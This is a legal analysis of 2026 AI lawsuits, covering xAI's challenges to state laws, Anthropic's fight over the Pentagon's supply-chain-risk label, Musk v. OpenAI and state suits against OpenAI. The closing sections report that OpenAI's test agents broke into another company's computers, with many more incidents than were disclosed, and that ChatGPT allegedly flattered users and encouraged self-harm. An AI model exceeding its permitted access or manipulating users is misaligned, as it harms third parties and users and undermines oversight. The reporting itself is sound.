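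The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, joined a brief by the AI Coalition of Data Integrity. Open Markets Institute (2026) said that a handful of companies were becoming the gatekeepers of AI and that competition and accountability required transparency. The institute had also filed a brief supporting the publishers suing OpenAI. One of those publishers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, also planned to file in support of California. Copyright owners could use a developer's summary as the *Kadrey* plaintiffs used Meta's paper on Llama.

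Accounts of the appeal don't mention any outside group filing in support of xAI. Other developers share its interest in keeping data secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, and a company that has complied with a law can't easily argue that compliance is ruinous. They may also be content to let xAI pay for the case, since they would benefit if it won without having publicly opposed transparency.

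### Colorado

The Colorado law that xAI challenged went further than disclosure. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them would also have had to document the risks and tell people when AI was involved.

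xAI sued the state's attorney general on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. The federal government backed the company. President Trump had singled out Colorado's law in an executive order the previous December, which said the law might force AI models to give false answers in order to avoid treating groups differently. The same order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Before the end of April, a court order halted enforcement. On May 14 Polis signed a narrower law in its place.

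SB 24-205 was in trouble long before xAI sued, so the suit alone doesn't explain the law's repeal five weeks later. Polis had expressed reservations on the day he signed it and asked legislators to improve it. Technology companies lobbied against it for two years. In 2025 the legislature could not agree on changes and postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. That deadline gave legislators a reason to act in the spring of 2026 even without a lawsuit. So did pressure from the federal government, which had threatened to withhold broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous.

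The suit probably had more effect on the bargaining. Before the order, people who liked the original law could refuse a weak compromise and wait for June 30. Once a court had halted enforcement, they risked having no working law, so a narrower one would have looked more attractive. The federal government's support for the suit also made that risk more credible, since Colorado faced a long case against an opponent with vast resources.

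Based on the history alone, xAI's suit probably sped up a retreat that Colorado had already begun. Colorado's earlier drafts would be the best evidence of how much the suit changed. If legislators had already proposed most of the cuts before April 9, the suit mainly affected the timing, but it deserves much more of the credit or blame if the important cuts appeared only after the order.

The order came within three weeks of the complaint, too soon for a court to have settled whether a state can make developers guard against discrimination. Other states therefore have no precedent from Colorado. Their legislators may still conclude that an ambitious AI law can attract a well-funded lawsuit before it has protected anybody, and that a state may prefer to rewrite the law rather than defend it.

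## Anthropic v. Department of War: a developer's limits on use

xAI went to court to escape rules that states had written. Anthropic went to court over rules it had written itself, which limit what the US military may do with its Claude models. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to give up two of those rules. Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March 2026. It won the one in California and lost the one in Washington, and neither result is final.

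### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Both were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

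In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also wrote that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

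On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth threatened to either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the label official on March 3, under two laws.

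### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the newer of the two laws sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
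| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| First ruling | March 26: Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures | April 8: the court refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government also planned to appeal her August ruling, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

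The D.C. Circuit explained its April refusal by weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, two of the same three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon, and Karen Henderson dissented.

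Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that, for now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures, including the order to other agencies and the ban on unrelated business.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The court had not decided by November 20.

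### Punishment for speaking

Lin relied first on the First Amendment. A company claiming that the government punished it for speaking must show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

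Officials had given Anthropic unusually good evidence. Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The official justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to a contract.

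The government argued that it would hardly have kept negotiating if Anthropic's criticism were the problem. Lin instead concluded from the email that officials wanted to punish the company publicly and might then have quietly made a deal with it.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive. It accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority contrasted that refusal with Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Lin had focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, which was closer to the dispute.

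Even if Lin's view prevails, this ground protects what a developer says about its limits more than the limits themselves. She counted Anthropic's private explanations to officials as protected speech, which would help a company that negotiates quietly. But that company would still have to prove why the government punished it, which would be much harder if the next defense secretary didn't post about it.

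### What the Pentagon had the power to do

Lin's other grounds depend less on motive. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage, such as malicious code, not at suppliers that openly insist on particular terms. This reading would protect any developer that states its limits in advance, regardless of the tone officials take.

The government conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. Under that ban, a cloud company that sells to the Pentagon might have had to stop selling Claude to hospitals. The lack of legal authority for such a ban would also protect other developers, and this protection may matter more to most of them than a lost military contract.

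She also found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before imposing the label, since nothing showed a need to hurry. Hegseth had skipped other steps too. Section 3252 requires him to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters contained no such discussion. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The Pentagon could avoid these mistakes and still reach the same decision.

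Although Anthropic won on other claims, Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that her final order leaves the military free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling removes much of the protection that Lin's reading of Section 3252 offers. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about that law, but held that the 2018 law is broader and requires no bad motive. They wrote that its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also excused the lack of advance notice, because Anthropic got a chance to respond later and failed to change Hegseth's mind. The Pentagon can choose the 2018 law next time, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear the challenge.

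The ruling could affect how developers train models as well as what they write in contracts. Anthropic had shown that it cannot change or switch off a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this in California. The D.C. majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". By that reasoning, training a model to refuse certain military requests might count as manipulating it to deny a function. The court did not reach that conclusion, but a developer that sells to the military would have to consider the risk.

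Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Her reading fits the list better, even though the 2018 law covers "any person" and Section 3252 covers only an "adversary". The majority can cite that difference, but it widens who can create a risk without changing what they must do to create one. Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

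### The government's case

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and set its own terms. Hegseth told Amodei that other companies had never raised such concerns and that companies would not hold "any veto power" over the military. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, developed this argument in the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute's lawyer Joel Thayer says a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", and that those most accountable to the public should define the terms of war.

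The government also argued that it could not trust Anthropic, because a language model is hard to inspect and a supplier that disapproved of a mission might alter the next version in ways that tests would miss. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

Michael said he had doubts partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic replied that Michael had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Michael also said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. If so, commanders would understandably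 object.

On free speech, the government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without talking to the press. It added that courts give officials more freedom when they act as buyers than when they regulate the public. Lin answered that blacklisting a company across the government and the defense industry goes far beyond ending a contract.

Finally, the government asked judges to defer to its judgment, since they know little about which suppliers might endanger a military operation and a mistake could get soldiers killed. Ordinary purchasing decisions might also leave Claude in other contractors' products. The D.C. majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of checking every contractor's use of Claude.

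The argument about choosing suppliers is strong, but it only justifies buying a different model. Justifying the label requires a reason to think that Anthropic would secretly tamper with its own product, and in California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black box model. A company that announces its objections beforehand and offers to help the customer switch seems unlikely to sabotage its product. The point about contractors is better. Lawfare suggests that the Pentagon could tell its main contractors not to use Anthropic on particular contracts, which would be slower but would not require calling the company a threat.

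Deference to the government also needs a limit. When Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not say no.

### Whose safety the briefs defended

The D.C. Circuit's docket lists 15 briefs supporting Anthropic at the main stage of the case and one, from Thayer, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations. Anthropic lost despite having more briefs on its side.

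Employees of Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's competitors, filed one of the briefs supporting it. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counts 37 signers, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, though Lin counted 38. They signed as individuals, so the headline overstates their employers' involvement. They defended Anthropic's two limits and warned that punishing the company would discourage experts from discussing "catastrophic misuse" of AI. The signers come close to speaking for a public that faces large-scale risk, although they also have a professional interest in being able to argue with powerful customers.

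Lin used the employees' brief as evidence that the government's actions would frighten people into silence. She used the trade associations' brief the same way, though it described contractors' lost business and confusion about the rules. She did not need to decide whether the employees were right about autonomous weapons.

A coalition of human rights groups backed neither side. It included Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and Tech Justice Law, which had helped bring the *Garcia* case. In Tech Justice Law's *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW* (2026), the groups object that Anthropic's limits protect too few people. Its ban on mass surveillance of Americans leaves out non-citizens living in the United States, and its ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows software to recommend targets too quickly for the person approving each strike to check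 them.

The groups say the military already uses Claude this way in Iran, and they cite an estimate of more than 1,200 civilian deaths there. That figure covers the whole bombing campaign and does not show how many deaths involved Claude. But their argument about speed is sound, because a human decision is a weak safeguard if nobody has time to make it. They filed again in June, and Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026) reports that they asked Lin to remind both parties of their duties under international law. Her reasoning did not address this, since a company can suffer illegal retaliation whether its limits are strict or weak.

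So these groups spoke for third parties, the people an AI-assisted strike might kill, and the employees spoke mainly for the wider public. The government claimed a safety interest too. Michael warned in his memo that soldiers could die if Claude stopped working during an operation, which makes the troops somewhat like the injured users in the chatbot cases.

### Can a company stand in for the public?

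Anthropic could bring this case because it had a lot to lose. It estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. An American who merely fears AI surveillance, or a civilian who might one day live near a target, would probably lack standing. A developer also knows things about its model that they do not. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from understanding how Claude behaves and where it fails.

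But because the case rested on Anthropic's own injury, the courts considered whether the government could blacklist the company, not whether any AI system should select targets or watch a population. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the Pentagon may still use another developer's model for both. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. Altman criticised the blacklisting but admitted that the deal's timing "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In a leaked memo, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater".

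Anthropic was also free to give up the limits it was defending. It had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and it was still exchanging drafts with Michael on March 4. If they had reached a deal that weakened the remaining two limits, the people those limits protect could not have objected. This doesn't mean Anthropic was insincere, and it refused a very large customer at considerable cost. But companies compromise with customers, so the human rights groups had good reason not to let Anthropic speak for them.

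Thayer's point about accountability applies here, because nobody elected Amodei, but it is a better argument for action by Congress than for Hegseth's label. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" already excludes anything illegal, so if Congress banned autonomous killing or mass surveillance with AI, the ban would apply to every supplier, whatever the company negotiated.

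## Musk v. OpenAI: a safety argument in a dispute over a charity

Anthropic could have dropped its limits on military use at any time, because they were its own policy. OpenAI's founders appeared to bind themselves more tightly when they set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, since the law restricts what a charity's leaders may do with its assets. In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given about $38 million, sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue, so no court decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. But the case drew a brief arguing directly that the public has an interest in safe AI. Meanwhile, two state attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and attached safety conditions to it.

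### A promise without a contract

Musk alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, persuaded him to fund a lab that would put people ahead of profit, then built a business that enriched them and Microsoft. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In December 2024, it announced a plan to hand control of its operations to a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue profit but must also consider a stated public purpose.

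Musk had no signed agreement setting conditions on his donations, so he relied on emails. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed them in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). In September 2017 Musk refused to give more money until the others committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". OpenAI produced evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit.

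Even a clear promise would have left open who could enforce it. A company's shareholders can sue its directors, but a charity has no shareholders, and OpenAI described its beneficiary as humanity. If any member of the public could sue a charity, every critic might do so. The law therefore normally leaves enforcement to state attorneys general, who, as the local news site Piedmont Exedra explains, make sure that charitable assets serve charitable purposes. For OpenAI, these were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters.

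Under California's law on self-dealing by charity directors, only the attorney general, the charity itself, its members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorizes can sue. Musk had asked Attorney General Bonta for that authorization and received no answer. He had been a member of OpenAI until 2018, but Gonzalez Rogers held that former membership did not qualify him to sue, and she dismissed his self-dealing claim.

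Musk's main claim survived because he had donated to OpenAI. If his donations had created a charitable trust, he was its settlor, the person who provides the property. Two influential summaries of American trust law differ on whether a settlor can sue to enforce a charitable trust, and the judge followed the newer one, under which a settlor can. Musk could therefore sue over OpenAI's mission even though he ran a competing AI company and members of the public, whom OpenAI had promised to benefit, could not sue.

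### Encode's argument

Encode, one of the youth groups that supported Megan Garcia, filed its brief in December 2024 to support Musk's request for a preliminary injunction against the restructuring. LASST, the legal nonprofit that later defended California's training data law, says it helped write the brief. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, backed Encode in a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Encode and the 'godfather of AI' join Elon Musk's bid* (2025), objecting to OpenAI taking the tax benefits of a nonprofit and then abandoning its safety promises when they became inconvenient.

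Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) starts from the rule that a judge must consider the public interest when an injunction would affect people outside the case. Encode argued that the public has an obvious interest in avoiding extinction, and pointed out that Altman had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In case the judge doubted that risk, Encode also cited more immediate problems such as disinformation and biased algorithms, and a poll in which 86 percent of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

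Encode then had to connect safety to OpenAI's legal form. Under Delaware law, the directors of a charity have a special duty to advance its purpose. The directors of a public benefit corporation need only balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests, and they owe the public no duty. Encode named two safeguards that would probably disappear. The first was OpenAI's promise in its charter that it would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and help it instead. The second was the board's power under the existing structure, as Altman described it in a 2022 text message, to "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

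Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset, and that no amount of money could compensate the nonprofit for giving it up. OpenAI had warned its investors that money might not matter much in a world with AGI.

The comparison of directors' duties is the strongest part of the brief, because a judge can apply it without predicting how technology will develop. The argument about price is clever but relies on OpenAI's predictions without questioning them. It also leaves out the possibility that a nonprofit unable to raise enough money would end up controlling a lab that had fallen behind.

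### What the judge did with it

Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief over the defendants' objections and also accepted one from Jennings, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But her March 2025 ruling did not cite Encode's brief or discuss AI risk.

She refused the injunction because she considered it a "toss-up" whether Musk's emails had created a trust. She did think that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would serve the public interest. Encode wanted the same conclusion, but she reached it for a different reason, relying on OpenAI's incorporation papers. In the purpose clause she quoted, OpenAI promises technology that will "benefit the public" and commits to open-sourcing it "when applicable", but there is no mention of safety. Enforcing the clause literally could even reduce safety, because people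 can remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.

The lasting harm she identified also concerned money rather than AI. She agreed with Musk's lawyers that people should not be able to collect tax-deductible donations for a nonprofit and then use them to build a business, and the same reasoning would apply to a hospital or a museum.

Some commentators thought the judge was signalling that the restructuring was wrong and inviting the attorneys general to act. The forum post disputes this because everything she wrote about the public interest depended on whether a trust existed. That reading fits her words better, though she offered an early trial because of "the public interest at stake".

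### Why the employees' brief failed

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file their own brief, as Sharon Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them. They argued that ending the nonprofit's control would contradict OpenAI's charter and betray the employees and donors who had relied on it, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025).

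The judge rejected the employees' brief in a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), writing that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. This seems odd at first because the employees knew far more about OpenAI than Encode did.

Commenters on *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a LessWrong forum post, suggested two explanations. The first was that the employees described meetings, memos and promises, which Musk should have presented through witnesses, while Encode offered a perspective that neither side had. The second was timing, since extra facts can help a judge decide on an injunction but not on a motion to dismiss. The second explanation is more convincing because Encode's brief also contained many facts, including its polls.

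People who have worked inside an AI company will usually be more useful as witnesses than as amici. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the trial by video. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, she said that Altman had been deceptive with senior leaders, though she had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

### The trial

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the case should go to trial, having said at a hearing that there was "plenty of evidence" for a jury. In February the two sides argued over what jurors should hear about AI safety, Altman's brief removal in 2023 and the attorneys general's approval of the restructuring (Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*). Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness should be returned.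 He wanted about $134 billion and an order blocking the conversion.

Musk began testifying on April 28 and told the jurors that, in the worst case, AI could kill everyone. The judge cut him off and called a break. After the jury left, she told him, "you are instructed not to talk about extinction again", according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

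Her instruction seems right. The jurors had to decide what Altman and Brockman had promised and when Musk found out that they might not keep it. The chance of human extinction is irrelevant to both questions, and hearing about it could have made jurors want to punish OpenAI for something the case wasn't about.

She did not exclude safety entirely. Witnesses often referred to it, and OpenAI's lawyers used it against Musk by asking about xAI's safety record and his opposition to state regulation of AI. At the time, xAI was suing California and had just sued Colorado. LASST had also discovered from corporate filings that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation, although xAI had told the public and at least one court otherwise.

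The trial also brought out private documents. In a January 2018 email, Brockman told his co-founders that their "fiduciary duty should be to humanity". A few weeks later he asked in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Excerpts from the journal had become public before the trial, and by February the authors and newspapers suing OpenAI in New York were also demanding the journal. OpenAI called the demand a severe invasion of privacy.

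### Too late

On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, they found, which put his 2024 lawsuit outside a three-year limit, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not rule on whether Microsoft had helped to breach a trust, or on OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself acted unfairly by trying to hire away its staff (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

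OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, saying that Altman told Musk about the first for-profit entity in 2019. The judge thought then that she needed more evidence to settle it. A charity can therefore change its structure in stages, and a donor who waits to see how serious the changes are may lose the right to object. Attorneys general have more time, and California's has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust.

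Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026)). The appeal will be difficult because appeals courts rarely overrule a trial court on questions of fact, such as when Musk learned of the plans, and the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). In July the judge issued an order that could let his separate antitrust claims go forward, though she has been skeptical of them (Swift and Wilts's *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (2026)).

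### Was safety legally irrelevant?

One forum commentator predicted that a law clerk would read a brief about the dangers of AI and tell the judge that a foundation was worried about AI killing everybody, and that this did not seem relevant to the case. Nobody outside the judge's chambers knows what her clerks told her, but her rulings are consistent with the prediction. She decided the injunction without discussing the danger, banned talk of extinction at trial, and dismissed the case on timing grounds.

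Safety could have mattered in the case, and the prediction goes too far if it means otherwise. The public interest is one of the four factors a judge must weigh before granting an injunction, so Encode was addressing a question the judge had to consider. Safety could also have helped define OpenAI's purpose. If a court had found a trust whose purpose was safe AI, it would have had to consider whether the restructuring put that purpose at risk, and Encode's comparison of directors' duties would have been directly relevant.

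A court would have had to find that Musk sued in time and that his emails created a trust before it had any reason to consider what the trust protected. Safety groups could not influence either finding, because both depended on what Musk had written and known years earlier. A group that attaches a safety argument to someone else's lawsuit takes on any weaknesses in that person's case.

### The attorneys general's conditions

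Attorneys general face fewer of these obstacles. They have the authority to protect charitable assets, they can negotiate before anyone sues, and they can consult anyone they choose. LASST helped organise a coalition called Not For Private Gain, which urged Jennings and Bonta to protect OpenAI's mission. Former OpenAI employees signed its open letter in April 2025.

In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. That October Jennings announced she would not object to a revised restructuring, and Bonta signed an agreement with the company. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit appoints and can remove its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the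 release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

These terms answer much of Encode's brief, which objected that directors would have to balance safety against profit. Under the terms, directors may not weigh profit when deciding safety questions. The terms do not restore the board's power to cancel everyone's equity, but the power to stop a single release is probably more useful, since a board would hesitate to use a power that would destroy the company.

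The resemblance does not prove that the brief or the coalition caused the terms. LASST says its work "helped convince OpenAI to back off", but the claim appears on a page that asks for donations. Jennings and Bonta had a legal duty to review the restructuring whether or not anyone wrote to them. Meta had also asked Bonta to stop it, presumably in part for competitive reasons. Musk's offer of $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets in February 2025 had shown how much the charity might be giving up. OpenAI's retreat came four days after Gonzalez Rogers let the charitable trust claim go forward, so the lawsuit may have added to the pressure.

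Still, the coalition probably influenced the terms of the deal more than whether there was a deal at all. An official who wants only to protect a charity's assets would ask for a fair price or a large share of the new company. This deal has rules about which model releases a committee can stop, which suggests that somebody had persuaded the attorneys general to treat safety as part of what the charity owned. Drafts of the agreement or records of the meetings would show how much of this came from outside groups.

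It is unclear how much the conditions protect anyone. The nonprofit already had full control in May 2024, when OpenAI allegedly rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. The nonprofit's board had removed Altman the previous November but reinstated him within days. When the restructuring closed, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Users and safety groups cannot sue if OpenAI breaks the terms, which leaves enforcement mainly to the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware.

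## State lawsuits against OpenAI

Ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. Florida sued first, eight more states filed on October 14, and California followed on November 16. Most of their allegations concern ChatGPT and resemble those in the private injury suits. California's case is about AI agents that broke into another company's computers during OpenAI's tests. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of the states' claims yet.

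### What a state can do that a victim often cannot

A private plaintiff must have suffered an injury to sue. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, private plaintiffs have had to show since 2004 that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, but the state's attorney general can sue without showing any loss. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, relies on similar authority. His *Complaint* (2026) asserts that he can enforce the state's consumer protection act and bring common-law claims as "the public interest" requires.

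Private plaintiffs can ask for court orders about future conduct, as the Raines have. But a judge may doubt that the same person will be harmed again, and a family may give up the request in exchange for money. An attorney general sues on behalf of whoever might be harmed next, so such an order is often the main purpose of the case.

An attorney general can also demand documents before suing, whereas the newspapers suing OpenAI in New York had to file a case first and then spend years on discovery. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27.

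Florida started even earlier, opening a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April over the shooting at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists the records the state demanded, including organisation charts and the names of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. Those records would help identify who was responsible for the chatbot at the time. As with discovery, outsiders mostly see only what the state chooses to include in a complaint.

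### Florida

Florida's complaint has ten counts against five OpenAI entities, and nine of them also name Altman personally. Four counts rest on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable enough to help run a 2,000-acre farm, although it knew that the chatbot gave false and dangerous answers. The state wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent orders against misleading people about ChatGPT's risks and against collecting young children's data without parental consent.

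In its design defect count, Florida argues that the dangers of ChatGPT outweigh its benefits, and it cites human extinction as a harm that OpenAI's own leaders consider possible. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told Musk to stop talking about extinction because it had nothing to do with his claims, but a court that is weighing a product's risks has some reason to consider it. The argument is still weak, because such warnings are mainly about more powerful future systems, and a jury would be judging the chatbot that Floridians use now.

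One count in Florida's suit depends on a federal children's privacy law, although the state stressed that it was suing only under state law. The case went to federal court, but in September a judge there sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). If other federal judges agree, each state's case will stay in its own courts, and no single judge will be able to manage them together as Judge Schulman manages the families' suits in San Francisco.

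On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that went well beyond the complaint. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, and restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person. In the motion, he cites several incidents involving OpenAI's agents and argues that the company has itself called for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

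OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it could add safeguards, as Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. OpenAI can end that pause whenever it likes, so an injunction would add a limit the company could not lift on its own. But Florida's consumer act covers "trade or commerce", which it defines as activities such as advertising, offering and distributing goods or services. Training a model that is not yet for sale, in another state, does not obviously fit that definition. The requests about minors and misleading claims have a much firmer basis. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

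OpenAI responded that safe development starts with companies' own actions and that it would work with states on industry-wide policies. Its legal defense will probably resemble the one it has used against private suits over the Florida State shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI again argues in those suits that ChatGPT is not a product, and adds that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. Persuading a court that ChatGPT is not a product would defeat Florida's two strict liability counts but not its consumer protection counts, because the consumer act also covers services.

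### Eight states on one day

Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts on October 14. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states are suing under state consumer protection law and want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

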